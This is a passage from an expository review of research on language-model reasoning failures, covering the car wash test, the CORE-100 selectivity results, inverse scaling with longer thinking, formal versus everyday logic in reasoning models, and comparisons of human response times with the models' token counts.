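The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. In six models it was too small to outweigh the preference for walking at short range, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance. The need for the car was one consideration among others for this model too, but it was enough, mainly because the model had little preference for walking. For coffee 10 metres away its score was +0.9, which gives walking about 71% of the probability shared by the two answers. Its shift of −2.5 lowers the score to about −1.6 and walking's share to 17%.

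These scores are for immediate answers, because the models wrote no reasoning trace. Wunderlich did require GPT-OSS-120B to give its reasoning, and it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs. The two tests also differed in wording and distance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If habit alone explained these errors, models would err only towards the usual answer. To test this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios, each in two versions. In one version a hidden requirement rules out the obvious choice, and in the other a small edit removes the requirement. For instance, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. A model's selectivity is how often it chooses the action that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, minus how often it chooses that action when the requirement has been removed. A model that ignores the requirement has a selectivity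 of zero, even if it always says "drive".

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

*The first two columns give the share of answers that chose the action meeting the requirement.*

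All ten models acted on requirements that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored perfectly on the Car Wash Test, never missed a requirement here, but it acted on one in 18% of the cases where none existed. Some right answers to trick questions may therefore come from a tendency to choose the cautious option. The models did worst on the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. They met those requirements 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

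Familiar wording explains much of the car wash failure, and irrelevant numbers seem to have a similar effect. In Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, models avoided the trap less often as the number of irrelevant figures rose. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided it in 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Verifiable rewards, the main training signal for reasoning models, are easy to supply in mathematics and programming but scarce in everyday life. If this difference explains the models' uneven ability, training with such rewards should improve their mathematics far more than their everyday judgement. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, fit this prediction. R1 scored about 41 points higher than V3 on the 2024 AIME but only 12 points higher on SimpleBench.

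However, the failure cannot have started with this training, because GPT-4o and the Llama models did not go through it and were still wrong in all of Wunderlich's runs. At most, the training left an existing weakness in place. The car wash question is also easy to check, since a program only has to match the word "drive". Writing millions of varied everyday questions in advance is harder, and scoring a judgement such as whether a chart is too crowded is harder still.

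Training may also lead models to treat easy questions as difficult. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. One describes a room of $n$ people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often noted the resemblance to the birthday paradox and attempted its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant puzzle sentences, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

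Gema and colleagues suspect that training has encouraged models to recognise known problems instead of reading the actual question. Their results are consistent with this, but their experiment did not vary the training. A model could also learn the association from ordinary text, where a mention of shared birthdays nearly always leads to the birthday paradox. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model and reward only some of them for correctly answering many everyday questions.

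### Missing facts and facts that models fail to use

Models can miss easy problems even when they seem to know the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues found that models that went along with an impossible request usually answered correctly when asked directly about the fact they had overlooked. In the Car Wash Test, the small model GLM-4.7 Flash explained in one of its correct runs that walking would mean pushing or carrying the car. These results are hard to explain by gaps in what the models have read. Davis and Marcus doubted that a program could learn common sense from text, partly because writers leave out what every reader knows. On this view, a model gets the car wash question wrong because it has never read that a car must be present to be washed, so it should also fail when asked about that directly.

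CORE-100 also suggests that models can use the fact once it is stated. Llama 4 Scout missed 20% of the requirements. Adding a clause that stated the requirement, for example that a couch is too heavy to carry, improved its score by 16 points compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. GPT-OSS-120B missed 13% and gained 12 points. What texts leave out may still matter in another way, because models learn common habits from text much better than rare exceptions. Advice to walk short distances is common, while hardly anyone had reason to discuss walking to a car wash before February 2026.

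Perhaps, then, models store the fact but fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a Google Research study, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, either by completing the passage or by answering a question placed after it. It counted as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two of which ran in the opposite direction, from the club to the band. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than half the time.

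Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% without thinking. When models optimised for thinking used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered far fewer of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that thinking mainly helped them find stored answers rather than deduce or guess them.

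The gap looks larger than it would if storage and knowledge were each measured with a single test, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would "know" only $0.93^4\approx 75\%$ of the facts. Still, the failures were far from random, as Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones.

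This result applies only partly to everyday questions. What a car wash does is common knowledge. The Wikipedia questions also ask directly for the missing fact, while the car wash question is about transport, and the model has to notice that another fact matters. Failing to notice it is more like the problem of the robot waiter and the cockroach than like forgetting a name.

A model may notice the problem in a request and still get the answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then chose walking. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the trap, but that figure excludes the requests it correctly declined. With those included, it complied with about 56% of the requests whose problem it had recognised.

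A suitable prompt can make models use what they know. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a short framework called STAR, in which the model sets out the situation, task, action and result. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials and gave the right reason each time. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. With the second version, only two of the 20 responses both recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there.

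Li and colleagues caution that such fixes may only make a model say "drive" more often, which would look like success on the car wash question even if the model also said "drive" when the errand was to buy a gift card. They tried three kinds of prompt on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by about four points. The 100 correct explanations in the STAR trials are better evidence than 100 correct choices would be, but the gift card version would still be a useful test.

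Together, these experiments suggest that the car wash failure involves a strong cue for the usual answer and too little weight on a known fact that counts against it. The evidence that missing knowledge causes the failure is much weaker.

### Bodies and eyes

People learn about objects by handling them, while a language model learns mainly from text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes the view that models lack basic cognitive skills because they have had no physical or social experience to learn from. If so, models should do worst on physical and spatial questions, and practice in the world should help them more than additional text.

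Some results fit this explanation. The two hardest categories in BrainBench, at 40% each, were hidden physical requirements and questions about what someone can see from a given position. On Humanity's First Exam, most errors involved pictures. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed models drawings of two cups and asked how much water the second needed for the water in both to reach the rim at the same tilt. People do better at this when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. The models got 35–42% right with four options, and reasoning in words made no significant difference.

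Other results don't fit the explanation that models lack physical experience. Models also did poorly on BrainBench questions about the scope of a phrase, which don't require such experience. In Wu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse when a tool lacked a physical property than when a rule made the request impossible (30.3% against 63.1%), but GPT-5.5 did slightly better (52.8% against 46.4%). Lack of experience is a plausible cause of errors about tilting cups or objects in a picture, but it doesn't explain well why the few sentences added by the STAR prompt can correct Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistake, since they give the model no experience of driving.

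### Choosing the questions that models fail

Part of the gap comes from how people find the questions. The car wash post spread because four chatbots got the question wrong. If they had all answered correctly, it would have attracted no attention. Tang drew BrainBench's categories from collections of known failures. Wu and colleagues went further and rewrote requests that a strong model had handled too easily.

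The choice of test can matter so much that anyone who saw only one of two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro would badly misjudge the model. It avoided the trap in only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' requests, the third-lowest score of 12 models. In CORE-100, whose scenarios Li and colleagues fixed before querying any model, it met the hidden requirement 99% of the time and was the most selective model. The tests differ in format as well as in how their scenarios were selected. CORE-100 offers two actions to choose from, while Wu and colleagues required the model to object to the request without being offered that option.

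Collecting only the questions that models miss can make the gap between models and people look larger than it is, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. People would look foolish too if they were judged this way. Psychologists like the bat-and-ball puzzle because so many clever people get it wrong, even though they can subtract. But when people and models were given the car wash question in the same wording, people were right far more often than the average model. CORE-100 also found a clear weakness on questions of this type, without choosing them for their difficulty.

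### Is more thinking the cure?

Thinking helped with the Wikipedia facts, but telling models to think step by step made almost no difference on the everyday questions in CORE-100. Li and colleagues tried this with four models, and selectivity changed by about one point or less in each, although some of the models already reasoned by default.

Longer thinking can also make results worse, which researchers call inverse scaling in test-time compute. Gema and colleagues showed this by taking questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and adding up to five irrelevant sentences containing probabilities or snippets of program code. With little or no reasoning, all the models were nearly perfect on the questions with probabilities. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on those questions and about 80% on the ones with code.

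The researchers varied length in two ways. They either asked for more or less thinking, or let the model decide and ranked five responses to each question from shortest to longest. The second method can mislead, since a model may write more because it is already confused. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest when the model chose the length, but it showed no such drop when the researchers set the length. Its long responses may therefore have been more a result of confusion than a cause of its errors. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer thinking under both methods, which is stronger evidence that the extra thinking lowered accuracy.

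A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 thought longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted little. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. Longer thinking didn't hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests, so the problem depends on the task.

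That study tested models from 2025, but similar results have appeared since. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on letters, such as recognising palindromes. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer thinking to failure on questions about what other people believe and intend, and reports that limiting thinking tokens helped. One cause of the failures was that models started from the answer choices and tried to justify them.

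### When thinking harms people too

Deliberation can also hurt people's performance. For example, describing a face in words may make it harder to recognise afterwards. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning on six tasks where psychologists had found such effects in people. They expected reasoning to hurt models on tasks where the difficulty lies in putting something into words, but not where it comes from a human limit such as poor memory.

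On three tasks, models did get worse:

- The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%.
- It had to pick out a face from five that all fitted the same verbal description. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.
- It had to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list with reasoning and 2.9 without, apparently because reasoning drew it towards the general rule and away from the exceptions.

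The results differed on the other three tasks. People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of details they have to remember, but a model can reread them all. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the easiest version of that task from 81% to 95%. It also made GPT-4o much better at spotting contradictions, but hardly changed scores on the cup task. In the formally published paper, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) more cautiously described the effects on these three tasks as mixed.

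The study's largest drop, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o answering at once and o1-preview. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The similarity to people helps predict where written reasoning will hurt performance, but it does not show that models and people use the same process. None of the study's tasks resembles the car wash problem, where a person who stops to think will probably do better.

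### How a trace loses a right answer

A model can abandon a right answer because everything it writes in its reasoning trace becomes input for what follows. Once it has written about an irrelevant probability, it is more likely to write about it again. In the fruit questions, Gema and colleagues found traces in which the model began with the distractors, considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. The models also tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is useful in mathematics contests because the problems rarely include irrelevant details.

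A toy calculation shows why the same habit of checking can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it abandons a right answer with probability $a$ and corrects a wrong one with probability $b$. If its first answer is right with probability $p_0$, then after $n$ rounds the probability of a right answer is

$$p_n=p^*+(p_0-p^*)(1-a-b)^n,\qquad p^*=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

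With $a=0.02$ and $b=0.10$, $p^*$ is about 83%. On a hard problem where the first answer is right 10% of the time, ten rounds raise the chance of a right answer to about 63%. On an easy problem where the first answer is right 98% of the time, they lower it to about 87%. Real models do not follow such simple rules, and their chances of fixing or spoiling an answer surely vary with the question. But the calculation shows that even a model five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one can lose accuracy by continuing if its first answer is usually right.

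Stopping earlier would avoid some of this harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models could often have given the correct answer long before they stopped, and that some later lost it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the trace, peaks and then falls. It also cites cases where models kept thinking after being told to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer the user had supplied.

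The same pattern may explain why researchers disagree about whether thinking helps models recall facts. Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking and found a clear benefit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested adding more thinking and found that it did not reliably help and could do harm. Both findings can be right if a model needs only a little thinking to recall a fact, and further thinking adds nothing or introduces doubt.

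A fixed limit on thinking would be a crude remedy, because Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by thinking. A model has to distinguish which questions need thinking, and training can improve this to some extent. *Thinking Past the Answer* compared models that reason about pictures and found that DualMind-VLM, trained to predict a question's difficulty, wrote about five unnecessary steps on average, while the most wasteful model wrote about 15.

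## Do reasoning models follow formal logic where people follow ordinary meaning?

Formal logic and ordinary meaning sometimes give different answers about what follows from a statement. If a host says "you may have cake or fruit", nearly any guest will conclude that cake is allowed. That conclusion does not follow in standard textbook logic, so a model that rejects it makes no logical mistake but misinterprets the host.

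In formal logic, an argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. In conversation, people also expect remarks to be relevant, consider what else the speaker could have said, and assume that things are normal until they learn otherwise.

### What speakers leave to the listener

The philosopher Paul Grice explained much of this by the way conversation works. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She doesn't say that the garage is open, but her reply would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature. Listeners can work it out because they assume that speakers are cooperating by giving enough information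 but not too much, saying only what they believe and have evidence for, being relevant, and being clear.

Listeners expect speakers to give enough information, which helps to explain why "you may have cake or fruit" suggests that both are available. A host offering only fruit would normally not mention cake. This suggestion is an implicature, so the host can cancel it without self-contradiction by adding "but I forget which".

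Grice defended logic against philosophers' long-held assumption that words such as "if" and "or" differ in meaning from the corresponding logical symbols. He thought this was broadly a mistake that came from neglecting the conditions of conversation. On his view, a formal answer can be right about what the speaker said while an everyday answer is right about what the speaker meant.

### Conclusions that people take back

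Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that an extra premise can never make a valid argument invalid. In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989), the psychologist Ruth Byrne tested whether people reason this way. She told students that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. Some students also read a second conditional, which said that she will study there either if she has textbooks to read or if the library stays open. Sakama (2023), in *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, gives the share of students who drew each conclusion.

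| Second conditional | Essay, so library | No library, so no essay | Library, so essay | No essay, so no library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% | 71% | 46% |
| Textbooks to read | 96% | 96% | 13% | 4% |
| Library stays open | 38% | 33% | 54% | 63% |

The first two inferences, modus ponens and modus tollens, are valid. The other two are fallacies, because she might go to the library for another reason. Mentioning the textbooks reminded students of such a reason, and most stopped committing the fallacies. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) points out that mentioning the opening hours made most students withhold the valid conclusions, even though they had been asked what necessarily followed.

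That need not be irrational. Byrne suggested that speakers leave out of a conditional whatever the listener can take for granted, such as the library being open. Sakama represents the effect of the second conditional as a change in the rule:

$$\text{essay}\to\text{library}\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad(\text{essay}\land\text{open})\to\text{library}$$

We can't conclude where she will be from the new rule and the fact that she has an essay. If she is not in the library, she may have no essay or the library may be shut. The students who drew no conclusion may therefore have been reasoning correctly from a fuller premise than the written one.

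The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani and the psychologist Lance Rips offer a related explanation in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. They propose that people first consider only typical situations, in which the library is open, and that the second conditional leads them to also consider situations in which it is shut. Modus ponens is reliable as long as the range of situations stays the same, but here the range widens partway through the argument. Across the experiments they reviewed, about half of participants still accepted modus ponens after reading an extra condition like the one about opening hours, so Byrne's 38% is on the low side. The effect also persists when the instructions ask whether the conclusion "logically follows".

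### Two hundred short arguments

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested how language models handle conflicts between formal logic and ordinary meaning. The researchers, at Keio University in Japan, wrote or selected 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. A model had to decide whether statement B follows from statement A and answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each pattern has two labels, one for whether it is valid in standard logic and one for whether people ordinarily accept it.

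The labels agree for four patterns. For example, modus ponens and modus tollens are acceptable in both formal logic and ordinary judgement, while "it is raining, so it is raining and cold" is acceptable in neither. The labels conflict for the other six patterns, which cover 120 arguments.

The researchers compared four reasoning models with three models that had no reasoning training, all with published weights. They told those three to reason step by step, so that every model wrote out some reasoning. Two of the reasoning models, from the Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3 families, each had a counterpart built on the same base model but trained differently afterwards. Each model took the test three times.

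The reasoning models gave the expected answer every time on the four patterns where the labels match. The table shows how often each group gave the everyday answer on the other six patterns.

| Argument | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5 there is a blue car outside | No | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | 12.5% | 50.0% |
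| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Yes | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Yes | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Yes | 2.5% | 41.7% |

*Each row shows one example from a pattern of 20 arguments.*

Step-by-step reasoning alone does not explain the difference. Models without reasoning training accepted the cake type of argument 95% of the time when they answered immediately and 80% when they reasoned step by step. They rejected the "tell the truth or lie" type only 3.3% of the time when they answered immediately, compared with 50% when they reasoned step by step. In all six patterns, reasoning step by step made them less likely to say "yes", whether the everyday answer was "yes" or "no". This looks more like greater caution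 about accepting any conclusion than a preference for logic. Caution cannot explain the reasoning models' answers, because they usually accepted the blue car argument.

### The blue car and the cake

Introductory logic defines "if A then B" so that it is false only when A is true and B is false:

$$A\to B\quad\text{means}\quad\neg A\lor B$$

Since 2 + 2 is not 5, the conditional about the blue car cannot be false, whatever is parked outside. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Most people would reject it because they expect "if" to express some connection between the two parts.

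The reasoning models rejected arguments of this type in only three of 240 answers. One such argument had the premise that the Eiffel Tower is not in London and the conclusion that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. In its trace, Qwen3's reasoning version rewrote the conditional as $\neg A\lor B$, used the term "vacuous truth" and concluded "yes".

However, the definition that makes this answer correct is only one theory of "if", and according to Cariani and Rips, research over the past half century has largely moved away from it. They give the example of someone who denies the sentence "If the gardener didn't do it, the butler did". Under the textbook definition, a conditional is false only if its first part is true, so this person would have to believe that the gardener is innocent. Yet someone could deny the sentence because the cook is also a suspect. Cariani and Rips prefer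 a theory in which a conditional concerns a range of situations, and using it presupposes that its first part is true in at least one of them. No situation makes 2 + 2 equal 5, so the sentence about the car doesn't meet this condition, and a person who rejects it isn't necessarily being illogical.

In the cake example, standard logic is stricter than ordinary speech. An action is permitted, in this logic, if it happens in at least one situation where everyone obeys the rules. Suppose the rules allow fruit but not cake. Then there is a situation where you obey the rules and have fruit, which means you have cake or fruit. So "you may have cake or fruit" is true, even though "you may have cake" is false.

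Logicians cannot simply add the guest's inference, known as free choice, as a new rule. A situation in which someone has fruit is also one in which that person has fruit or takes the host's car. Standard logic therefore allows the first step below, and free choice would allow the second:

$$P(\text{fruit})\Rightarrow P(\text{fruit}\lor\text{car})\Rightarrow P(\text{car})$$

Here $P$ means "it is permitted that". By this reasoning, anyone allowed a piece of fruit would also be allowed to take the car. One can avoid this by changing the logic so that the first step fails, or by following Grice and treating free choice as something listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words. Ozeki and colleagues note that there is no consensus on the right account.

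### Measuring the preference for logic

To summarise a model's tendency in one number, Ozeki and colleagues define its formalist bias. They count the answers that match the formal label, subtract those that match the everyday label, and divide by the number of arguments on which the two labels differ. If a model gives 90 formal answers, 24 everyday ones and 6 of "undetermined" on the 120 arguments, its formalist bias is

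$$\frac{90-24}{120}=0.55$$

The score is 1 for a model that always follows formal logic and −1 for one that always gives the everyday answer, but it does not show how often a model answered "undetermined". A model that gave 66 formal answers, no everyday ones and 54 "undetermined" ones would also score 0.55. This affects the score of the Olmo version without reasoning training, which answered "undetermined" for about a fifth of the 120 arguments even when it reasoned step by step.

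The researchers also repeated the test with added instructions. In one version, they told the models to interpret language intuitively, as in everyday use, and consider what people would naturally infer. In another, they told the models to use strict formal logic and ignore conversational interpretations.

| Model | No added instruction | Everyday instruction | Formal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
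| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| **Other models** | | | |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

Without an added instruction, all four reasoning models leaned towards formal logic and the other three models leaned towards everyday meaning. The best evidence that later training matters comes from the two pairs of models that share a base model. Scores differ by 0.48 within the Olmo pair and by 0.72 within the Qwen3 pair. Training on answers that a program can check is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not vary it separately from the rest of the later training.

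Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give only limited control, because the formal instruction moved most models' scores close to 1 while the everyday instruction moved none close to −1. Yet the everyday instruction lowered the reasoning models' scores substantially, by 0.66 to 0.97. With it, Olmo's reasoning version gave the everyday answer to 75% of the 120 arguments, compared with 64% for its counterpart. Qwen3's reasoning version did so for 76%, compared with 80% for its counterpart. Much of the original difference for these two reasoning models therefore came from how they interpreted the question by default, rather than from an inability to find the everyday answer. The two GPT-OSS models still gave the everyday answer only about half the time.

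### Whose everyday reasoning?

The researchers started with a few examples of each pattern, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash generate more, and had annotators with expertise in logic choose the 20 that best represented each pattern. They didn't ask ordinary people to judge the resulting 200 arguments, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well individual arguments match human judgements.

The study labels modus tollens as acceptable in everyday reasoning, and every model accepted it every time. But according to a review that Cariani and Rips cite, only 41% to 81% of participants endorsed it in experiments using conditionals about which people had no prior beliefs. The models' perfect scores on this pattern are therefore clearer evidence that they agree with logicians than that they agree with people.

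The labels are also doubtful for the last two patterns in the first table of results, about taking the train and about rain. Both conclusions are typical implicatures, and Grice held that what a speaker says can be true even if the implicature is false. If asked whether "it might not be raining" follows from "it might be raining", a person could reasonably say no, even though they would usually assume it in conversation. But the gap remains without these two patterns. On the other four, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the other models.

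The wording of the task may have encouraged the models to answer formally, because asking whether "statement B follows from statement A" sounds like a logic exercise. The strong effect of the everyday instruction supports this explanation. But people in the library experiments kept using background assumptions under similar wording, so a logical-sounding question does not make everyone reason formally. This comparison is only suggestive because the people and the models judged different kinds of argument.

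Judging an argument also differs from acting on a remark. If a manager says that an AI assistant may book the train or the flight, the assistant might book either without asking again, even if the same model denies that permission to book the train follows from the remark. The Keio test did not examine such behaviour. None of its ten patterns added a condition to an earlier conditional either, so the perfect scores on modus ponens do not show whether reasoning models would withdraw a default inference as Byrne's students did.

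The results may not carry over to the strongest current models. Three of the four reasoning models use only about 3 to 5 billion of their weights for each token, and the researchers tested none of the leading commercial models. An earlier study of related inferences, *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), found that larger models generally did better, although almost all the models differed from reported human judgements on certain complex conditionals. Size alone may not remove formalist bias, since GPT-OSS-120B showed more of it than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

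Users sometimes need a formal answer. Mathematicians and programmers rely on vacuous truth when they accept that every item in an empty list is positive, and a model that rejected this could wrongly report an error in a sound proof. It can be hard to tell which standard a question calls for. Ozeki and colleagues told models to decide whether formal and everyday reasoning diverged and then use the more appropriate one. The formalist bias of Olmo's reasoning version fell to −0.48, but that of GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, at 0.60. Neither result is clearly better, because the arguments came without any context that would make one standard more appropriate.

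## Do people and reasoning models find the same problems hard?

Models usually write longer reasoning traces for problems that take people longer, and many models get wrong the same everyday questions that people do. But the match is far from complete, because it is weaker on at least one task that people do intuitively, and the strongest models avoid many of the mistakes people make.

### Response times and token counts

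In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the effort people and models put into the same problems. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' traces. They counted tokens because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on its effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, and they repeated the comparison with five others.

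*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) covered seven types of problem: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and abstract structure mapping. The last type consists of ARC puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new one. Within each type, the problems that took people longest tended to draw the longest reasoning traces from models. The pattern also held across types, with arithmetic taking people the least time and drawing the shortest traces, and ARC puzzles taking the most time and drawing the longest.

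Researchers summarise such a match with a correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1. Let $x_i$ be the logarithm of people's average time on problem $i$, and $y_i$ the logarithm of the model's token count. Then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 100 to 200 tokens counts the same as one from 1,000 to 2,000. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the MIT study's correlation averaged 0.57 within a problem type and was 0.97 across types. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89 for single types, although another later paper quotes 0.27 for relational reasoning.

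The average correlation of 0.57 within problem types is more informative than the correlation of 0.97 across types. Since $0.57^2\approx 0.32$, trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times within a typical type. The correlation across types is based on only seven points, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.8. It is also less surprising, because almost any measure of a problem's size would rank a short sum below a grid puzzle.

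### Similar effort, possibly different methods

A correlation of effort shows that whatever makes a problem demanding for people also tends to make it demanding for the model, but not that they solve it the same way. Suppose one person adds numbers column by column and another counts up one at a time. Both will take longer over 4,812 + 3,977 than over 3 + 4, so their times will correlate even though their methods have little in common. The psychologist Marin Dujmović made this objection to the MIT study by comparing a bird and a car. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that the match describes how two capable solvers spend their effort and is not evidence of a shared algorithm.

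Reading time is a further complication. A long question takes people longer to read, and it may also give a model more to write about. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured this in 160 everyday questions and found a correlation of 0.67 between a question's length and people's response time. If trace length had a correlation of 0.5 with question length, say, that alone would produce a correlation of about $0.67\times0.5\approx0.33$ between times and tokens. Arthur therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of question length $z$:

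$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Each question gave the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose such questions because their form doesn't show how hard they are. With syllogisms, a model might learn that certain forms are hard and write more whenever it sees them.

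After controlling for question length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. So reading time alone doesn't explain the match between people and models, which extends to common sense. The match may not depend on reasoning training, though. DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training but wrote out its steps, had a correlation of 0.20, and the difference from R1's 0.33 could be due to chance.

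### Does the match survive a change of effort?

Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long reasoning traces even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting made almost no difference to accuracy on five of six tasks. They suggested that trace length might reflect learned habits of verbosity rather than how much work a problem needs.

Hu and Wang tested GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on six of the MIT study's seven problem types. The average correlation with people's times was about 0.51 at every setting. They conclude that models learn how to distribute effort during training, and that the setting only imposes an upper limit. But the setting hardly changed the length of the traces, and on arithmetic it made practically no difference. Hu and Wang wrote in their methods that a stable match would be uninformative in that case. Their experiment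 therefore supports an upper limit better than the claim that the match holds when effort really changes.

Their arithmetic results are a better answer to Vankov. They made sums harder in four ways, such as adding a third number or requiring a carry, as in 47 + 38. Harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed much the same pattern, which a general habit of writing a lot would not produce.

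Hu and Wang also cite earlier work in which small models learned to imitate the traces of stronger models. The small models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. This suggests that the match comes from practice at solving problems rather than from the style of the text.

### Invented words and joined problems

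The match largely disappeared in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), which used invented Italian words. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two invented words seemed closer in meaning, for example whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer to *alcolismo* (alcoholism). In another, 60 other speakers matched an invented word to one of two real ones. People partly agree on such choices because parts of a word can suggest a meaning.

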